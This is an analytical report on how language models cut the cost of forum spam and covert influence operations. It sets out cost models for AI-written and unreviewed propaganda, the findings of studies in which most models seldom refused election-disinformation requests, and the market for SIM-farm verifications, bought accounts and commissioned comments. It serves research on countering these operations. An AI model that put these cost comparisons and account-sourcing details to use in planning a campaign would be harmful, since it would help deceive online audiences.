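# Language models and the cost of forum spam and influence operations

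## What spam and influence operations are, and what they cost before language models

Forum spam is the posting of unwanted messages in online communities to sell or advertise something or to raise a website's search ranking. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to sway the opinions of a target audience, and states, political parties and hired firms all run them. Both need large amounts of text that seems to come from ordinary people. For most of the internet's history, people typed that text, pasted it or filled in templates. Language models, which generate text from written instructions and power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, can now write it for them. Whether that makes an operation much cheaper depends on how much of its budget went to writing.

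### Clicks, beliefs and the look of support

Much forum spam carries an affiliate link, a tracked link that pays whoever posted it a commission on resulting sales. *The economics of spam*, a set of lecture notes from MIT CSAIL, puts the usual commission at 30 to 50 percent of the money a spammer brings in. The affiliate programme handles most of the rest of the business, including the banks, so the spammer only has to get people to click. The spammer can also tell quickly from the commissions whether a campaign worked.

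*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes operations that try to persuade an audience, operations that try to activate people who already hold a belief, and operations that only try to distract. Its definition of an influence operation, given above, covers true and false messages from any source. Operators usually post behind personas, which are invented identities with a name, a history and a manner of writing. Russian accounts, for example, posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists. Astroturfing is the use of many false accounts to imitate spontaneous public support. It can work without changing anyone's mind, as long as onlookers believe the support exists.

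Researchers mostly measure these campaigns by clicks and shares, which Goldstein and colleagues consider a poor measure of influence. They add that uncertainty about influence has helped intelligence agencies exaggerate what their operations achieved.

### What an operator pays for

Spammers and propagandists face much the same bills, in different proportions:

- Writing: the posts and comments themselves, and the harmless filler that makes an account look lived in.
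- Accounts: registering, buying or stealing them, and keeping them in use.
- Audience: getting the text in front of people, through followers, groups, advertising or lists of addresses.
- Conversation: answering people who reply, in character and on the subject.
- Management: hiring staff, choosing targets, handing out talking points and checking the work.
- Losses to moderation: replacing the accounts, posts and links that platforms remove.

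Language models most directly affect writing and conversation. Musser warns in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) that, for some operations, writing may cost less than maintaining false accounts or finding the right channels.

Operators had ways to save on writing long before language models. The crudest is copypasta, the same text pasted from many accounts. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Smoke and mirrors* (2023) traced copied posts supporting the war in Ukraine on Russian social media and found that about 83 percent of the users who pasted one did so more than once, averaging eight copied posts each. One municipal deputy in Volgograd published 9,574 pro-war posts in a year and a half. Copypasta costs almost nothing to produce, but it links the accounts that use it, and Goldstein and colleagues note that investigators often discover campaigns this way.

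Templates make the repetition a little harder to spot. A sentence with three gaps and five interchangeable words for each gap yields 125 different versions. Email spammers were using templates on an industrial scale by 2008, when *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich et al., 2008) described how Storm worked. Storm was a network of infected computers that sent spam on its owners' orders. Each computer received a message template, a list of addresses and a set of "dictionaries" of words to fill the gaps, so that every message differed and content filters had less to match. A template still can't produce a reply to a question or a comment on that morning's news.

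Operators hired people for that work. In 2013 a manager at what became Russia's best-known troll factory explained why to Alexandra Garmazhapova, a reporter who had applied for a job there. He told her that the aim was to increase visits to a website and that software could do this, but "robots work mechanically" and search engines sometimes ban them. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, recounts the interview.

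### Spam email: cheap words, expensive delivery

The best evidence on what spam earned comes from the same study of Storm. Kanich and colleagues ran eight machines inside the network as relays, passing orders from the owners' servers to the computers that sent the spam. They changed the orders so that links led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites, then counted the visitors. They tracked 469 million emails in three campaigns, one of which advertised an online pharmacy.

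Over 26 days the pharmacy campaign sent almost 350 million emails. Roughly 10,500 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy something, about one for every 12 million emails. The attempted purchases would have totalled $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that their study covered about 1.5 percent of the network, implying total pharmacy revenue of around $7,000 a day on average and $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. At the higher rate, Storm would have brought in roughly $3.5 million a year if it had sent the spam continuously, before the affiliate programme took its share. The researchers warned against applying their rates to other campaigns, and 28 attempted purchases is a small sample to extrapolate from.

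Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 to deliver a million emails. At that price, this campaign would have cost more than $25,000, about nine times what it earned. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's owners were probably sending the pharmacy spam for themselves, since no paying customer could have made money on it. Filtering was also a constant burden. Of the 40,864 infected computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on a single widely used blacklist.

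The cost of writing hardly appears in these accounts. One template produced hundreds of millions of messages, so getting the text for free would have saved Storm's owners almost nothing. But a spam comment on a forum has to fit the discussion around it for moderators and readers to leave it alone, so the writing cost recurs with each post.

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion, or about $100 for each dollar of revenue. A business that earns so little can be sensitive to modest increases or decreases in its costs.

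### Russia's paid commenters

Influence operations that argued with people, or seemed to, spent far more on labour. The Internet Research Agency in St. Petersburg employed over 400 people in March 2015, according to Global Voices (2015). They managed thousands of accounts and mixed prepared pro-Kremlin talking points with posts about photography, fashion and sport, so the agency also paid for writing that had no political message. In DIIS's *My life as a troll*, Lyudmila Savchuk, who worked there for two months from January 2015, describes a day shift from nine to nine and a night shift until six, with a few hundred people always at their desks.

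The agency's jobs paid well by local standards. Two former employees described their pay to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster. One said she earned 40,000 rubles a month when most journalists made 25,000 to 30,000, and the other, Marat Burkhard, said he received 45,000 for meeting his quota. A third employee earned the same salary as Burkhard, which Time converts to around $700. Musser, who used wages like these to model the cost per post, estimates the agency's advertised pay at $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. The range is wide because the ruble collapsed in late 2014 and because nobody outside the agency knows exactly how many hours the staff worked.

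By Burkhard's account, the agency also paid three people to stage a single exchange on an internet forum. In his team, one member played the "villain" who criticised the authorities, a second answered with a picture, and a third posted a link in support, according to Business Insider's *Russian internet trolls are trained to spread propaganda in three-person teams*. Ordinary readers then saw a critic lose an argument. Each comment was supposed to be at least 200 characters long.

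Cyber Front Z operated in a similar way. It appeared on the messaging service Telegram in March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Cybertroops for the domestic front*, Klochkova (2022), a reporter for the St. Petersburg outlet Fontanka, describes getting hired by Cyber Front Z and working there for a day. The job offered 45,000 rubles a month, off the books, for shifts of two days on and two days off. Each worker was expected to write 200 comments a day, each two or three sentences long. A hundred people worked each shift. Supervisors known as curators picked the videos to comment on, suggested what to say, handed out passwords for Google accounts and counted the day's comments from screenshots. A recruiter let slip that the team had previously written fake reviews for goods on Russian shopping sites, so at least some of its members had moved from commercial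 spam to propaganda.

| Operation and task | Expected output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, political posts, 2013 | about 100 a day | GIJN |
| Internet Research Agency, Twitter accounts, 2014 | 5 to 6.25 tweets an hour | Musser |
| Internet Research Agency, forum comments | 135 per 12-hour shift, about 11 an hour | RFE/RL |
| Cyber Front Z, comments, 2022 | 200 per shift, about 20 to 25 an hour | Klochkova; hourly rate from Musser |

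The spread probably reflects differences in the work as much as differences in the workers. Someone who runs a Twitter persona has to keep it plausible from week to week, while a comment under a popular video reaches the video's existing audience and needs almost no account history. At about 15 shifts a month, Cyber Front Z paid about 15 rubles per comment, or 11 to 15 US cents at that month's exchange rates, excluding the cost of curators, the office and the accounts.

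### China's government commenters

The largest estimate of handmade propaganda comes from China. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in Jiangxi province. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted from them 43,757 posts that workers had reported as completed assignments. Such commenters were rumoured to earn 50 Chinese cents a post, or about 8 US cents (Musser's paper mistakes the sum for half a US dollar), but the researchers found no sign of payment per post. More than 200 government offices had contributed 99.3 percent of the posts, and the researchers guessed that writing them was part of the staff's jobs. A language model would save a government in that position working hours rather than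 per-post fees.

The posts rarely contained arguments. In a random sample of 200, none taunted a foreign country or addressed a controversial question, and about 80 percent of the full set was cheerleading: patriotic slogans, tributes to martyrs, and inspirational quotations. They came in bursts, often when officials had reason to fear protest. On the day of deadly riots in Xinjiang, the district reported having made hundreds of posts about local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". King and colleagues infer that the purpose was to change the subject. Posts that distract are easier to write than posts that persuade, which makes them an obvious candidate for automation. However, the researchers found strong evidence that people had written all the posts in this set.

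Their national figure of 448 million posts in 2013 is extrapolated from this one district. They first scaled up one year of leaked posts to allow for accounts missing from the archive, which gave 154,216 posts, or 0.531 for every internet user in Zhanggong. They applied that rate to Jiangxi and then scaled the provincial total to the country, but the two calculations use inconsistent user counts. The provincial one implies about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi, while the national one uses 14.68 million, which raises the rate to 0.7255. Applying Zhanggong's own rate to the whole country gives about 328 million posts. The often-repeated claim that the government fabricated 1 in 178 posts on commercial sites is also too high by the paper's own numbers, since 212 million posts among 80 billion is closer to 1 in 380. The total is still in the hundreds of millions if Zhanggong was typical,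 but the leaked posts aren't enough to establish whether it was.

### What a language model changes, and the forecast of 2023

A language model generates text a small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of the instruction and the text so far, based on patterns in the vast body of writing it was trained on. An operator who asks 200 times for a comment on the same video gets 200 differently worded comments. The instruction can set the language, the length, the opinion, and the supposed author's age and temperament, and it can include a stranger's reply for the model to answer. A model therefore costs little to use, like a template, but has much of the flexibility of a hired writer. The operator still needs accounts to post from and people to read the posts.

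In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues predicted how language models would affect influence operations. Their report, a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew on a workshop of 30 specialists held in October 2021. They called the exercise "inherently speculative", but were highly confident that propagandists would find language models useful. They grouped their predictions under actors, behaviour and content.

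On actors, they expected cheaper text to draw in more propagandists of more kinds and to give an advantage to firms for hire that automated their writing. On behaviour, they expected campaigns to become easier to expand and costly tactics, such as tailoring messages to individuals, to become affordable. They thought new tactics might also appear, especially chatbots that talk to targets one at a time. On content, they expected messages to become more persuasive, especially where the propagandist knew little about the audience's language or culture, and campaigns to become harder to discover once propagandists stopped reusing the same text.

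Specialists at a 2020 workshop that Musser quotes disagreed over whether automated disinformation would be cheaper than human labour. Goldstein and colleagues made their forecast conditional on more than text, since an operator also needs reliable access to a model, a way to distribute its output, and an audience that the message affects. Some of their predictions could therefore come true without the others. Text could become nearly free while the same few states and firms still run most operations, and campaigns could stop using copypasta while investigators still catch them by their accounts.

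## The cost of writing a post, by hand and with a model

In 2023 Musser estimated how much a propagandist could save on writing alone. Musser treated a campaign as a long run of short posts of about 40 tokens each, and compared the cost of one more post across different ways of writing it. Language models read and write in tokens, and companies charge for the models by the token. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.

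Paying someone to write a post costs the hourly wage, w, divided by the number of posts that person writes in an hour, L:

cost by hand = w / L

With a language model, the worker writes the prompt, reads what comes back, and then approves it, edits it lightly or throws it away. If reviewing an output is α times as fast as writing a post, the worker gets through αL outputs an hour. Each output costs w/(αL) in wages, plus the inference cost, IC, of having the model generate it. Only a share p of the outputs, the usable rate, is good enough to post, so the operator pays for 1/p outputs to get one post:

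cost with a model and a reviewer = (w / (αL) + IC) / p

The language model saves money when this second cost is lower than the first. Multiplying both by pL/w turns that condition into p > 1/α + (IC × L/w). The last term is small when an output costs much less than paying a worker to write a post, and dropping it leaves p > 1/α, or α > 1/p. For example, if one output in four is usable, a reviewer has to work more than four times as fast as a writer for the model to save money.

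| Quantity | Range | Midpoint | Where Musser got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| w, hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | $5.47 | job advertisements and press reports on Russian operations |
| L, posts written per hour | 5 to 25 | 15 | the same reports |
| α, speed of review relative to writing | 2 to 10 | 6 | studies of programmers |
| IC, inference cost per output | $0.0006 to $0.024 | about $0.01 | prices of commercial models in 2023 |

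At the midpoints, a writer earns $5.47 an hour and produces 15 posts, so a post written by hand costs about 36 cents. A reviewer on the same wage checks 90 model outputs an hour, or 6.1 cents per output, and inference adds 1 cent. If three quarters of the outputs are usable, each usable post costs 7.1 / 0.75, or about 9 cents. The model saves money as long as more than about 19 percent of its outputs are usable.

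Because the ranges are wide, Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each value at random from its range. On average, the model broke even at a usable rate of 0.25, with a 95 percent interval of 0.12 to 0.51. At a usable rate of 0.75, it saved about $3 million over ten million posts, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. This average is higher than the $2.7 million calculated from the midpoints because some draws combine high wages with very slow writing, which makes posts written by hand extremely expensive. All these figures assume that no AI company cuts off the operator's access.

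Some states' covert campaigns have produced more than ten million posts. Musser used the sizes of the files Twitter released about these campaigns to estimate that accounts linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted around 17 million tweets, and accounts linked to Turkey 15 million. The Russian total was about 5 million. Many of the Saudi and Egyptian tweets were automated quotations from the Quran, which cost almost nothing to produce even without a language model.

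### What the fall in token prices changes

Wages make up 86 percent of the cost of a reviewed output in the midpoint example, so a cheaper model can reduce only the remaining 14 percent. Model prices have since fallen substantially, though unevenly.

GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model on sale when Musser was writing, cost $60 per million output tokens. OpenAI's late-2026 price list has GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $10. Prices fell much further for the cheapest models. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by roughly 80 percent, to $1.20 per million output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions growing pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, costs $1.32 at peak hours and half that at other times, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.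 Customers can also buy it from other hosts, such as Doubleword, which charges 18 cents, or 9 cents if the customer can wait up to a day.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found the same split across the market. The price of economy models halved about every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models about every 1.55 years, while flagship prices showed no clear trend. Du attributes this to the premium that companies charge for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance is falling by anywhere from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

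Musser counted only the tokens the model writes. A realistic request also includes instructions, a description of the persona and the conversation to answer, which might add 500 tokens. The table below shows the midpoint example recalculated with those tokens, at late-2026 prices and without lengthy reasoning by the model. The reviewed rows assume 75 percent of outputs are usable, and the unreviewed rows assume the operator posts everything.

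| Method | Inference cost per output | Cost per post | Cost of 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | none | 36 cents | $3.6 million |
| Reviewed, Musser's 2023 midpoint | 1 cent | 9.4 cents | $940,000 |
| Reviewed, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.56 cents | 8.9 cents | $890,000 |
| Reviewed, DeepSeek V4 Flash at peak rates | 0.03 cents | 8.1 cents | $810,000 |
| Unreviewed, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.56 cents | 0.56 cents | $56,000 |
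| Unreviewed, DeepSeek V4 Flash at peak rates | 0.03 cents | 0.03 cents | $2,700 |

Inference with DeepSeek costs less than a thirtieth of Musser's midpoint, but this lowers the cost of a reviewed post by only about 1.3 cents, and a free model would save almost nothing more. Across Musser's ranges, free inference would lower the average break-even rate from about 0.25 to 0.20.

The fall in prices matters more to operators who pay very low wages. *Tailored Truths* (2025), an experiment on persuasion by chatbots, puts skilled clerical pay in India at about 50 to 80 cents an hour. A worker who earns 50 cents an hour and writes 15 posts an hour costs 3.3 cents per post. When inference cost 1 cent per post, 47 percent of a model's posts would have had to be usable for it to compete with that worker. At DeepSeek's price, about 17 percent need to be.

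Inference can also become more expensive if the model uses more tokens per comment. A thousand tokens of reasoning before each comment would add 4 cents per output with GPT-6.2 Astra and bring the cost of a reviewed post to about 14 cents. Gartner (2026) estimates that agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. At 30 times the tokens, a comment would cost 17 cents in inference with Astra and under 1 cent with DeepSeek. An operator who wants an agent to find and answer discussions therefore has good reason to use a cheap model, as long as it writes well enough.

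### How many outputs are usable

The usable rate is the hardest of these quantities to estimate because it depends on the task and the operator's standards as well as on the model. Musser did not set a value for it, but cited as an illustration an earlier experiment in which 16 of 18 propaganda articles written by GPT-3 (89 percent) met the low standard of making the intended argument.

In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024) tested 13 models, released between 2019 and April 2024, with 2,200 requests for material that a British election disinformation campaign might use, including news story openings, account biographies, posts and replies. Only three models explicitly refused more than a tenth of the requests in any category.

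The researchers then asked 2,340 people to judge whether items were written by a person or a machine. Each participant saw an equal mix of human writing and the output of one model. Participants most often mistook the output of Llama 3 for human writing, 62 percent of the time, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59 percent. If those figures were usable rates, both models would exceed the top of Musser's break-even interval.

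A stricter operator might want an item to convince at least three quarters of readers that a person wrote it. Only 19 percent of Llama 3's items did, and at that rate a model roughly breaks even with human writers at the midpoints of Musser's estimates. But this standard is severe, because the participants, unlike typical forum readers, knew to look for machine-written text. On average, they also took both models' items for human writing more often than they did the items people had written, so an operator who applied the same test to human employees would probably discard most of their work too. The newer models in the study also tended to do better than the older ones, and all of them are far behind those on sale in late 2026.

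Real operators often accept low-quality material. *Cheap Tricks*, a collection of case studies by Graphika, a company that investigates influence operations, describes mass-produced content that includes stiff artificial presenters and generic websites built from templates. An operator who will post almost anything can use nearly every output, but people may not read it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from February 2026, describes posts generated in a single batch, some of which drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none.

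### Posting without review

If nobody checks the output, each post costs only the inference, IC. Musser found that this was cheaper than human writing throughout the ranges above. A set-up cost, FC, is recovered after FC / (w/L − IC) posts, where w/L is the cost of writing a post by hand. With Musser's averages of 44 cents for a post by hand and 1 cent for inference, $600 spent on preparing a model is recovered after about 1,400 posts.

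Estimates of a model's cost advantage differ widely depending on whether they include human review. The most elaborate chatbot in *Tailored Truths* cost about 0.45 cents per debate. The paper compares this with a NewsGuard figure of $660 a month for Russian workers who write 100 comments a day. Counting a debate as three comments, it concludes that the chatbot is 147 times as cost-effective. Musser's midpoint estimates, which include a human reviewer, give a factor of about four.

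An operator who skips review saves money but gives up some protection. Musser doesn't estimate the cost of a bad post, but the same quantities can be used to work out when review is worth the money. At the midpoints, reviewing an output costs 6.1 cents. If a quarter of outputs are unusable, preventing one bad post costs 24 cents. Review is then worthwhile if a bad post does more than 24 cents' worth of damage, for instance by exposing an account that took months to build. If only 1 percent of outputs are unusable, preventing one bad post costs about $6. So as models improve, review becomes harder to justify for all but the most valuable accounts, and more operators can get the large savings in the bottom rows of the table.

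A model can also check the posts in place of a person. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared people with GPT-5.2 at labeling TikTok comments for hate speech. Labeling a comment cost 8.3 cents with people and about a tenth of a cent with the model. If screening propaganda with a model cost the same, a usable post written by DeepSeek and checked by another model would cost under a fifth of a cent, even with a quarter of the outputs thrown away. The savings depend on the second model rejecting the outputs that a person would.

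Some operators have evidently posted text without reading it. In April 2023, according to Musser, networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message. This doesn't show that whole campaigns ran without people. None of the influence operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 had relied on AI-generated material alone. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, said the operators were mixing human and machine writing (Michigan Public, 2024).

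In its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes a later case in which someone connected with Rybar, a pro-Kremlin media group, used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments. Accounts that seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world then posted them on X and Telegram. Generating comments in batches cuts the time spent on prompts, but it's unclear from the report whether anyone read them before they were posted.

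*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that operators can already fully automate the production of propaganda, using small models that they run privately. The personas in its tests wrote in a consistent style across different contexts. This consistency helps an operator maintain an identity, but the paper notes that it might also help investigators recognise the accounts. The tests covered only the production of text.

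### How well the assumptions hold up

Musser's wage and output figures come from a handful of reports about Russian operations. Errors in these figures would hardly affect whether a model saves money at all. The costs with and without a model both scale with the wage, so the wage drops out of the rule α > 1/p. In Musser's tests, nearly all the uncertainty about the break-even rate came from α.

The dollar savings depend on wages. Cyber Front Z, the commenting operation described earlier, paid its workers 11 to 15 cents a comment. At 13 cents, ten million comments would cost $1.3 million by hand, so no model could save that operator $3 million. The midpoint of 36 cents assumes a much higher wage and slower writing than at Cyber Front Z. NewsGuard's figure works out to 22 cents a comment if the employees work every day of the month, and 30 cents if they work 22 days. The $3 million estimate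 therefore looks high for the cheapest kind of comment. It may suit Twitter personas better, because they took workers longer to run.

The evidence for the value of α is weaker. Musser took it from studies of programmers who accepted or rejected code suggested by a model. In one study, programmers accepted a quarter of the suggestions and became 6 percent more efficient overall. On average, they checked four suggestions for each one they kept, and the four checks took 94 percent of the time they would have needed to write the code themselves. One check therefore took 0.94 × 0.25, or 23.5 percent, of the writing time, so α is 1 / 0.235, or about 4.26. Another study, of GitHub's coding assistant, implies a value between 9 and 10.5 if programmers accepted suggestions at a similar rate.

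Writing code differs from writing comments, and studies of other office work found smaller gains. The overall gain in output per hour is α multiplied by p, so Musser's midpoints with a usable rate of 0.75 imply that a worker with a model produces 4.5 times as many posts. Of the studies Musser cites, one found that call centre staff became 14 percent more efficient, and another found that college-educated professionals finished their tasks in 37 percent less time. Musser set these aside because they didn't report how often workers rejected a model's suggestions. If propagandists saved 37 percent of their time, wages per post would fall from 36 cents to about 23, saving around $1.3 million over ten million posts.

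The hate-speech study paid people £9 an hour, about $12, to label short comments, and labelling 5,000 of them cost $416. If all of that went on wages, they judged around 144 comments an hour. Musser's midpoints assume 90 reviewed outputs an hour, which is therefore a plausible pace for someone who only approves or rejects. Writing prompts and making edits would slow a reviewer down. Musser points out that careful editing makes more outputs usable but lowers α.

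The cost model also leaves out quality. Human writers can lower their costs by pasting the same text repeatedly, and Musser's output figures already reflect whatever shortcuts they took. A language model gives the operator differently worded posts, often in better English or Japanese than the staff could write, but the estimated savings don't include the value of these improvements. Better quality may be what some operators want most. Odessa Journal's *AI helps Russian and Chinese troll networks improve quality and multilingual reach* summarises a study of fake accounts on X between 2024 and 2026, which found that operators were using AI to improve their content and reach more languages rather than simply to post more. The researchers identified the accounts with software that was 86 percent accurate on average, so they may have misclassified some.

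Some organisations may have little interest in saving money. Musser suggests that a bureaucracy could even have a reason to avoid language models if it rewards departments for their headcount. Governments that rely on salaried officials, as in Zhanggong, save only working hours. Firms for hire have a stronger motive to cut costs, because they keep the difference between their fee and what they spend. Convenience can matter more than saving money or time. Musser recalls that analysts in the 2010s expected a wave of Russian deepfakes, but faked images stayed a minor part of Russian operations until easy-to-use image generators appeared.

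Models can also save staff time on other tasks. The operators in OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), who probably worked from China, used ChatGPT for short comments and cartoons, and also to edit work reports and help design systems for monitoring social media. But writing is only part of a campaign's cost. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that persuasion by chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for persuasion by people. The cost of reaching voters limited the savings.

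### Why training a private model rarely pays

An operator who wants a model that no company can monitor can download an open-weight model and use it as it is, fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the desired writing, or train a new model from scratch. Musser compared the last two options. The fine-tuned model cost $600 and produced usable output 85 percent of the time. The new model cost $4.6 million, an estimate of what it cost to train GPT-3, and its output was always usable.

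At the midpoints, a reviewed post costs 8.3 cents with the fine-tuned model and 7.1 cents with the new, perfect model. The new model saves about 1.2 cents a post, so it recovers its training cost after around 370 million posts. In Musser's simulations, the threshold is roughly 410 million posts, with an interval of 82 million to 1.1 billion. This threshold is close to the disputed estimate of 448 million posts a year for the whole Chinese government, whose commenters were spread over many offices with separate budgets.

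Musser calculates that a new model that could work without any human involvement would pay for itself after 10.7 million posts, compared with writing them by hand. But an operator who could do the same with a free open-weight model would save nothing by training another. In CSET's plain-language summary of the research, Musser concludes that a decent model that is cheap to fine-tune will almost always be more cost-effective than a much larger one that has to be trained from scratch.

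OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, but anyone can still adapt an open-weight model. Running one privately costs more than generating the same amount of text through a company's paid model service, but both are inexpensive. Williams and colleagues priced 300 news articles, a month's supply at ten a day, at about $4,500 from a Chinese content service, $9 with Llama 3 on a rented machine and 30 cents through Google's paid service for Gemini. A reviewer earning Musser's midpoint wage and spending five minutes on each article would add about $137, many times the cost of either model.

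## Accounts and audiences, which cheaper text does not supply

A language model can write a comment for a fraction of a cent, but the operator still needs an account to post it from. To tie each account to a real phone, most platforms require SMS verification, in which the new user enters a code texted to a phone number. Businesses now help operators get around this check by renting out phone numbers for just long enough to receive a code.

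### How fake accounts are made

The larger vendors run SIM farms, banks of equipment that keep thousands of phone cards connected to mobile networks. A customer chooses a platform and a country, enters the number the vendor supplies, and gets the verification code from the vendor. According to Vilnius police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network*, suspects in Lithuania travelled around Europe buying SIM cards from different operators, and police found about 75,000 of the cards in raids in October 2025. The same month, police in Latvia shut down a service with 40,000 active cards that supplied numbers to people in more than 80 countries, CyberScoop reported. iTnews' *Euro cops take down cybercrime network with 49 million fake accounts* reports that almost 50 million accounts were created through the service. That is more than 1,200 for each active card, though the service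 had presumably used up many others.

One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. In the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, Anton Dek, who co-led a Cambridge study of this market, explains that vendors recover the cost of a card from platforms in high demand, such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit by selling verifications for the rest. Vendors also sell virtual numbers, which phone-service companies supply to businesses in bulk. These are cheaper, but they carry data that helps platforms recognise and block them. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one big vendor's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent, mostly because of the difference between virtual and SIM-card numbers. If the less reliable vendor charged for failed attempts, each working account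 would cost almost five times the list price.

Software can also register accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, tested this for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga. Their program opened accounts on TikTok, YouTube, X and Instagram using verification codes from commercial phone and email services. X and Instagram typically added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to stop software, but a paid solving service could get past it. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the automated accounts immediately. In a separate test, the researchers built a system that wrote posts with GPT-4o, generated pictures and published everything on all seven platforms in the study without further human help. Automation can therefore cut some of the staff time spent on accounts and posting, as well as on writing.

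### What a phone verification costs

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks the daily price of SMS verifications on more than 500 platforms. Dek and his colleagues analysed a year of its data, up to July 2025, in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025). According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the team identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic, and looked among the top ten for those that openly listed both prices and stock. A script collects these figures for each combination of country and platform. The index averages the prices, giving more weight to those at which more verifications are available. These are asking prices, so the index doesn't show how many verifications vendors sell.

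| Verification | Average price |
|---|---|
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 |
| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom, all platforms | $0.10 |
| Russia, all platforms | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 |
| TikTok or LinkedIn, worldwide | $0.11 |
| X or Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 |

Accounts registered in Japan and Australia are expensive because SIM cards cost more there and buyers face photo ID rules, which makes it harder to stock a SIM farm. An operator can often avoid these prices by registering an account in another country. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, points out that a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election and most users won't notice.

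WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. The researchers think this explains why account prices on the two platforms rose before elections. They examined eight platforms during the 30 days before each of 61 national elections, held between summer 2024 and summer 2025. Prices rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Covert campaigning would produce this pattern, but the index doesn't identify buyers, and scammers may also want more local accounts around a vote. The increase is too small to deter many buyers, since 15 percent of the average WhatsApp price is 15 cents.

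A finished account can cost less than the average verification. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found Instagram accounts for 0.8 euro cents and X accounts for 1.3. This may be partly because sellers use each phone number for several accounts on the same platform. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) gave an example using prices from 2013 and 2014, the only matched set they could find. A code for one Google account then cost 14 cents, but the cheapest verified accounts sold for 8.5 cents. A SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents, and abusers were using single numbers for five or more accounts. Anyone who assumed one number per account would have overestimated the seller's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

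### Two hundred comments for ten euros

Customers who don't want to run accounts can buy comments ready-made. The Cambridge team cites a market rate of €10 for 200 comments, from an earlier round of the NATO centre's experiment (Fredheim, Bay and colleagues, *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*, 2023). That is about five cents per comment, in euros or dollars. Musser's average for a handwritten post is 44 cents, and even the lowest value in Musser's range, for the worst-paid and fastest writers, is 6 cents.

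Musser's figure covers a person's time on every post. A comment vendor can instead fill orders with software, reusing stock phrases and accounts that have already served other customers. The five cents has to cover those accounts and the vendor's profit as well as the text, so the text must cost the vendor much less.

Prices may have fallen further since. In 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €121 on comments for their own test advertisements and received 17,442, or 0.7 euro cents each. But Instagram posts received more than three times the number of comments ordered, while TikTok posts received none.

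A model can save little money here. Ten million comments at five cents each cost about $500,000, a sixth of the $3 million that Musser estimated a model could save on the same number of posts. Paying a person to review a model's output costs more than the vendor charges for a delivered comment, so a vendor would have to post without review. The vendor's main gain would be comments that vary and respond to the post above them. Operations that currently pay staff to write original comments can save much more.

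### What accounts add to the cost of a post

If an account costs *a* and the platform removes it after *k* posts, the account adds *a/k* to the cost of each post. A ten-cent account that lasts for ten posts adds one cent per post, the same as Musser's midpoint for generating the text. At DeepSeek's price of about 0.03 cents a post, the same account would have to last for more than 300 posts to cost less per post than the text. Over ten posts, a WhatsApp account at the average price adds 10 cents per post, and an account verified in Japan adds 49 cents, more than Musser's average for writing a post by hand.

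Removal rates vary as much as prices. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake likes, comments, shares and followers on seven platforms in autumn 2025, identified the accounts that delivered them, and checked five weeks later which of those accounts were gone.

| Platform | Price of a ready-made account, in euro cents | Fake accounts removed within five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% |
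| X | 1.3 | 82% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% |
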